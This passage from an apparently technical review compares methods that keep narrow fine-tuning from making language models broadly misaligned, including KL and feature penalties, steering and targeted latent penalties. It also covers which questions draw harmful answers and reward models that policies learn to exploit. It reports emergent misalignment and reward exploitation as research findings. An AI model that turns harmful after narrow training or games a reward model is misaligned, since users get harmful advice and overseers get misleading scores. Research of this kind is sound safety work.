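| Preventive steering | 1.00 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 |
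| Random safe data, 5% | 2.33 | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| Selected safe data, 5% | 0.79 | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 36.1 |

LDIFS had almost no effect on general misalignment. The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment, but it also made the model worse at the narrow task and prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic at all.

The calculation above suggests that the coefficient of 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used should let the model learn new answers, so that last result may reflect slow training rather than the minimum of the loss. The penalty did not block learning on every unfamiliar task. On questions about Faroese texts, which the original model never answered correctly, the model reached 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. One possible reason is that the original model was confident about ordinary arithmetic and had to unlearn it, while it had less to unlearn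 in Faroese.

How much of the narrow behaviour the KL penalty removed also depended on the dataset. On insecure code, a coefficient of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and left misalignment within the domain almost unchanged. On legal data, the same coefficient only reduced general misalignment to 18.38%. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the rate to about 2–3% but also removed most of the narrow behaviour.

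Preventive steering adds a vector associated with an "evil" persona to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much the training data push the weights in that direction. The method worked well here, but failed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering but did not improve with it.

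Selected safe data gave the best overall balance. Kaczér and colleagues started with ordinary harmless conversations and scored each by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did:

$$s = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{misaligned}} - \ell_{\text{aligned}}}{\ell_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. They mixed the highest-scoring examples into the training data, leaving out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

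Each score in the table comes from a single training run. The KL result on legal data is 2.21% in the main comparison and 2.96% in a separate table with the same coefficient, so differences of about a percentage point mean little. The gap between KL and LDIFS is far larger. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the KL penalty cut misalignment on legal data from 40.8% to 5.8%, but the comparison at that size does not include LDIFS.

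### Why the feature penalty failed

Kaczér and colleagues took their results as a sign that the LDIFS coefficient hardly matters, which would suggest that LDIFS did not fail because its coefficient was too small. They tried five values from 0.01 to 1. On legal data, general misalignment stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%, and misalignment within the domain stayed between 20.4% and 22.2%.

But a strong enough penalty must affect training, because if the features at every anchored layer matched the reference exactly, fine-tuning could change the answers only through the layers after the last anchored one. Since a hundredfold increase in the penalty affected neither the unwanted behaviour nor the learning of the task, it is more likely that none of these penalties constrained training much. If so, LDIFS's good score on redefined arithmetic is only weak evidence for the method. Mukhoti and colleagues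 used a coefficient of 10 in vision, but they first scaled the features to length 1, so their value is not a guide to what a language model would need. Measuring how far the features moved with and without the penalty would help settle the question.

Another possible explanation is that LDIFS anchors features only on the training text, while the failures occur on other questions. This can't be the whole reason, because the KL penalty used the same text and worked. Safe data from outside the task also helped but wasn't necessary.

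The penalty may also have constrained the wrong thing. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised changes in just 20 internal quantities of Llama-3.1-8B, called latents. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

They began with the latents that changed most when the model became misaligned on bad financial advice. They then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned model's to see whether it repaired the damage. The latents that did both most reliably, without making the answers incoherent, formed the final set. For those that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

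$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{0}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's current value and $z_k^{0}$ its value in a frozen copy of the original model. A matching term covers latents that fall. Movement in the harmless direction costs nothing.

The same 20 latents worked across six training domains, most of them kinds of bad advice. At one setting, penalising them reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, with a relative loss of 4% on the narrow task. Penalising random latents had little effect, and penalising those that changed the most achieved only part of the reduction. Over a range of strengths, the method also offered a better trade-off than a KL penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed the penalty only on the training text, but they chose the latents using 44 separate general prompts. A penalty on task inputs can therefore work, at least when other data are used to choose what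 to penalise.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the view that a few directions matter most. Removing a small set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona-related directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations had no effect.

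A general feature penalty strong enough to hold these few directions would also hold all the others, including those the task needs. A targeted penalty can be much stronger before it interferes with learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed that strength. A coefficient of 1,000 reduced misalignment on the financial data only from 40% to 21%, while a coefficient of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%. LDIFS with coefficients well above 1 might therefore prevent emergent misalignment, but it would probably also make the task harder to learn.

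Freezing the later layers made the targeted penalty more effective. Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the penalty at layer 20 of 32, so training could still change the later layers in ways that bypassed it. When they froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and the answers stayed almost as coherent as before. But misalignment returned when training continued for several more passes, with or without the freezing. Restoring the original activations at layer 20 removed it again, so the earlier layers had evidently changed along directions that the 20 latents did not cover. Adding newly identified latents to the set kept misalignment lower.

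### Distance from the training data

Some questions unrelated to the training prompts produce far more harmful answers than others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) claims that the original model's activations predict which ones. For 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, they measured the cosine distance between each question's activations and the average activations of the training prompts. This distance measures a domain gap in the original model rather than model drift.

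After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models usually make more errors on inputs farther from their training data, but here the training data cause the harm, so more distant questions are less affected. Similarly, in the theory of feature distortion, fine-tuning changes features least for inputs unlike the training data.

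The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions with similar distances, which removes much of the variation, and they chose the layer with the strongest correlation in each case. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), questions near the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. With Euclidean distance, the correlation reversed for one model, Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, because the distance mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors.

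Distance also failed to predict harmfulness when the researchers paraphrased a question or added a random token to the end. These edits could change harmfulness a great deal, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from a misaligned model, so it can't be used as a warning before the first such model exists.

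Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a compatible result by another method. Using the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, they explained 20–50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning moved the activations of training prompts and unrelated questions in similar directions, which helps explain how a penalty computed only on training text can protect answers to other questions.

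Researchers still disagree about whether one set of directions can protect against every harmful dataset. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and removing it cut that model's misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's misalignment rose to 15.28%. Directions from different kinds of advice, by contrast, closely resembled each other. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model it examined. The training data included risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, so the overlap may partly reflect how similar such datasets are. Similarity between datasets may also partly explain why the 20 latents worked across domains.

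### Does KL drift predict forgetting?

The KL penalty's success raises the question of whether change in a model's output also measures damage better than change in its features. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined this for forgetting. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. Both methods improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each new task (mathematics, science questions and tool use), but supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on older benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

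To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task they could repeat many times. They trained a network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the original network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "4", 0.1 to "2" and 0.2 to odd digits. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.875 and 0.125, and the KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is 0.22. If the network were instead trained to always answer "2", its answers would be equally correct, but the divergence would be 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling a model's answers and keeping the correct ones gives the smallest possible divergence.

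They then tested how well different measures of change predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing. All the output measures used only digit images.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

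The same change in activations accompanied different amounts of forgetting under supervised training and reinforcement learning, but the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was the same for both. The researchers then chose, from the correct digit labels, those that minimized KL divergence. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends more on which answers a model learns than on the training algorithm.

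The relation was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the figure of 0.96 without noting that it comes from the digit task. The comparison with activations also comes from that task, so it is weak evidence about feature distance in large models. Forgetting and emergent misalignment are also different failures, because a model can keep its scores on general benchmarks and still give harmful advice.

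### Reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers. It is usually a language model whose next-token head has been replaced by a new head that outputs a single number, $r$. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

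where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if the scores are equal it is 0.69.

The reward model's new head starts untrained, and Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning distorts features when it starts this way. The reward model must also judge prompts and answers unlike its training pairs. Errors there are especially harmful because the language model trained against it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

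*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposes keeping the original next-token head beside the new reward head. Both heads read the same features, and an added text-generation loss trains the model to retain its ability to generate text. The paper reports that this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data and harder to exploit. Unlike LDIFS, which ties each feature vector to its old position, this method lets the features move as long as the model can still generate text from them. This makes the constraint more like a KL penalty than a squared distance.
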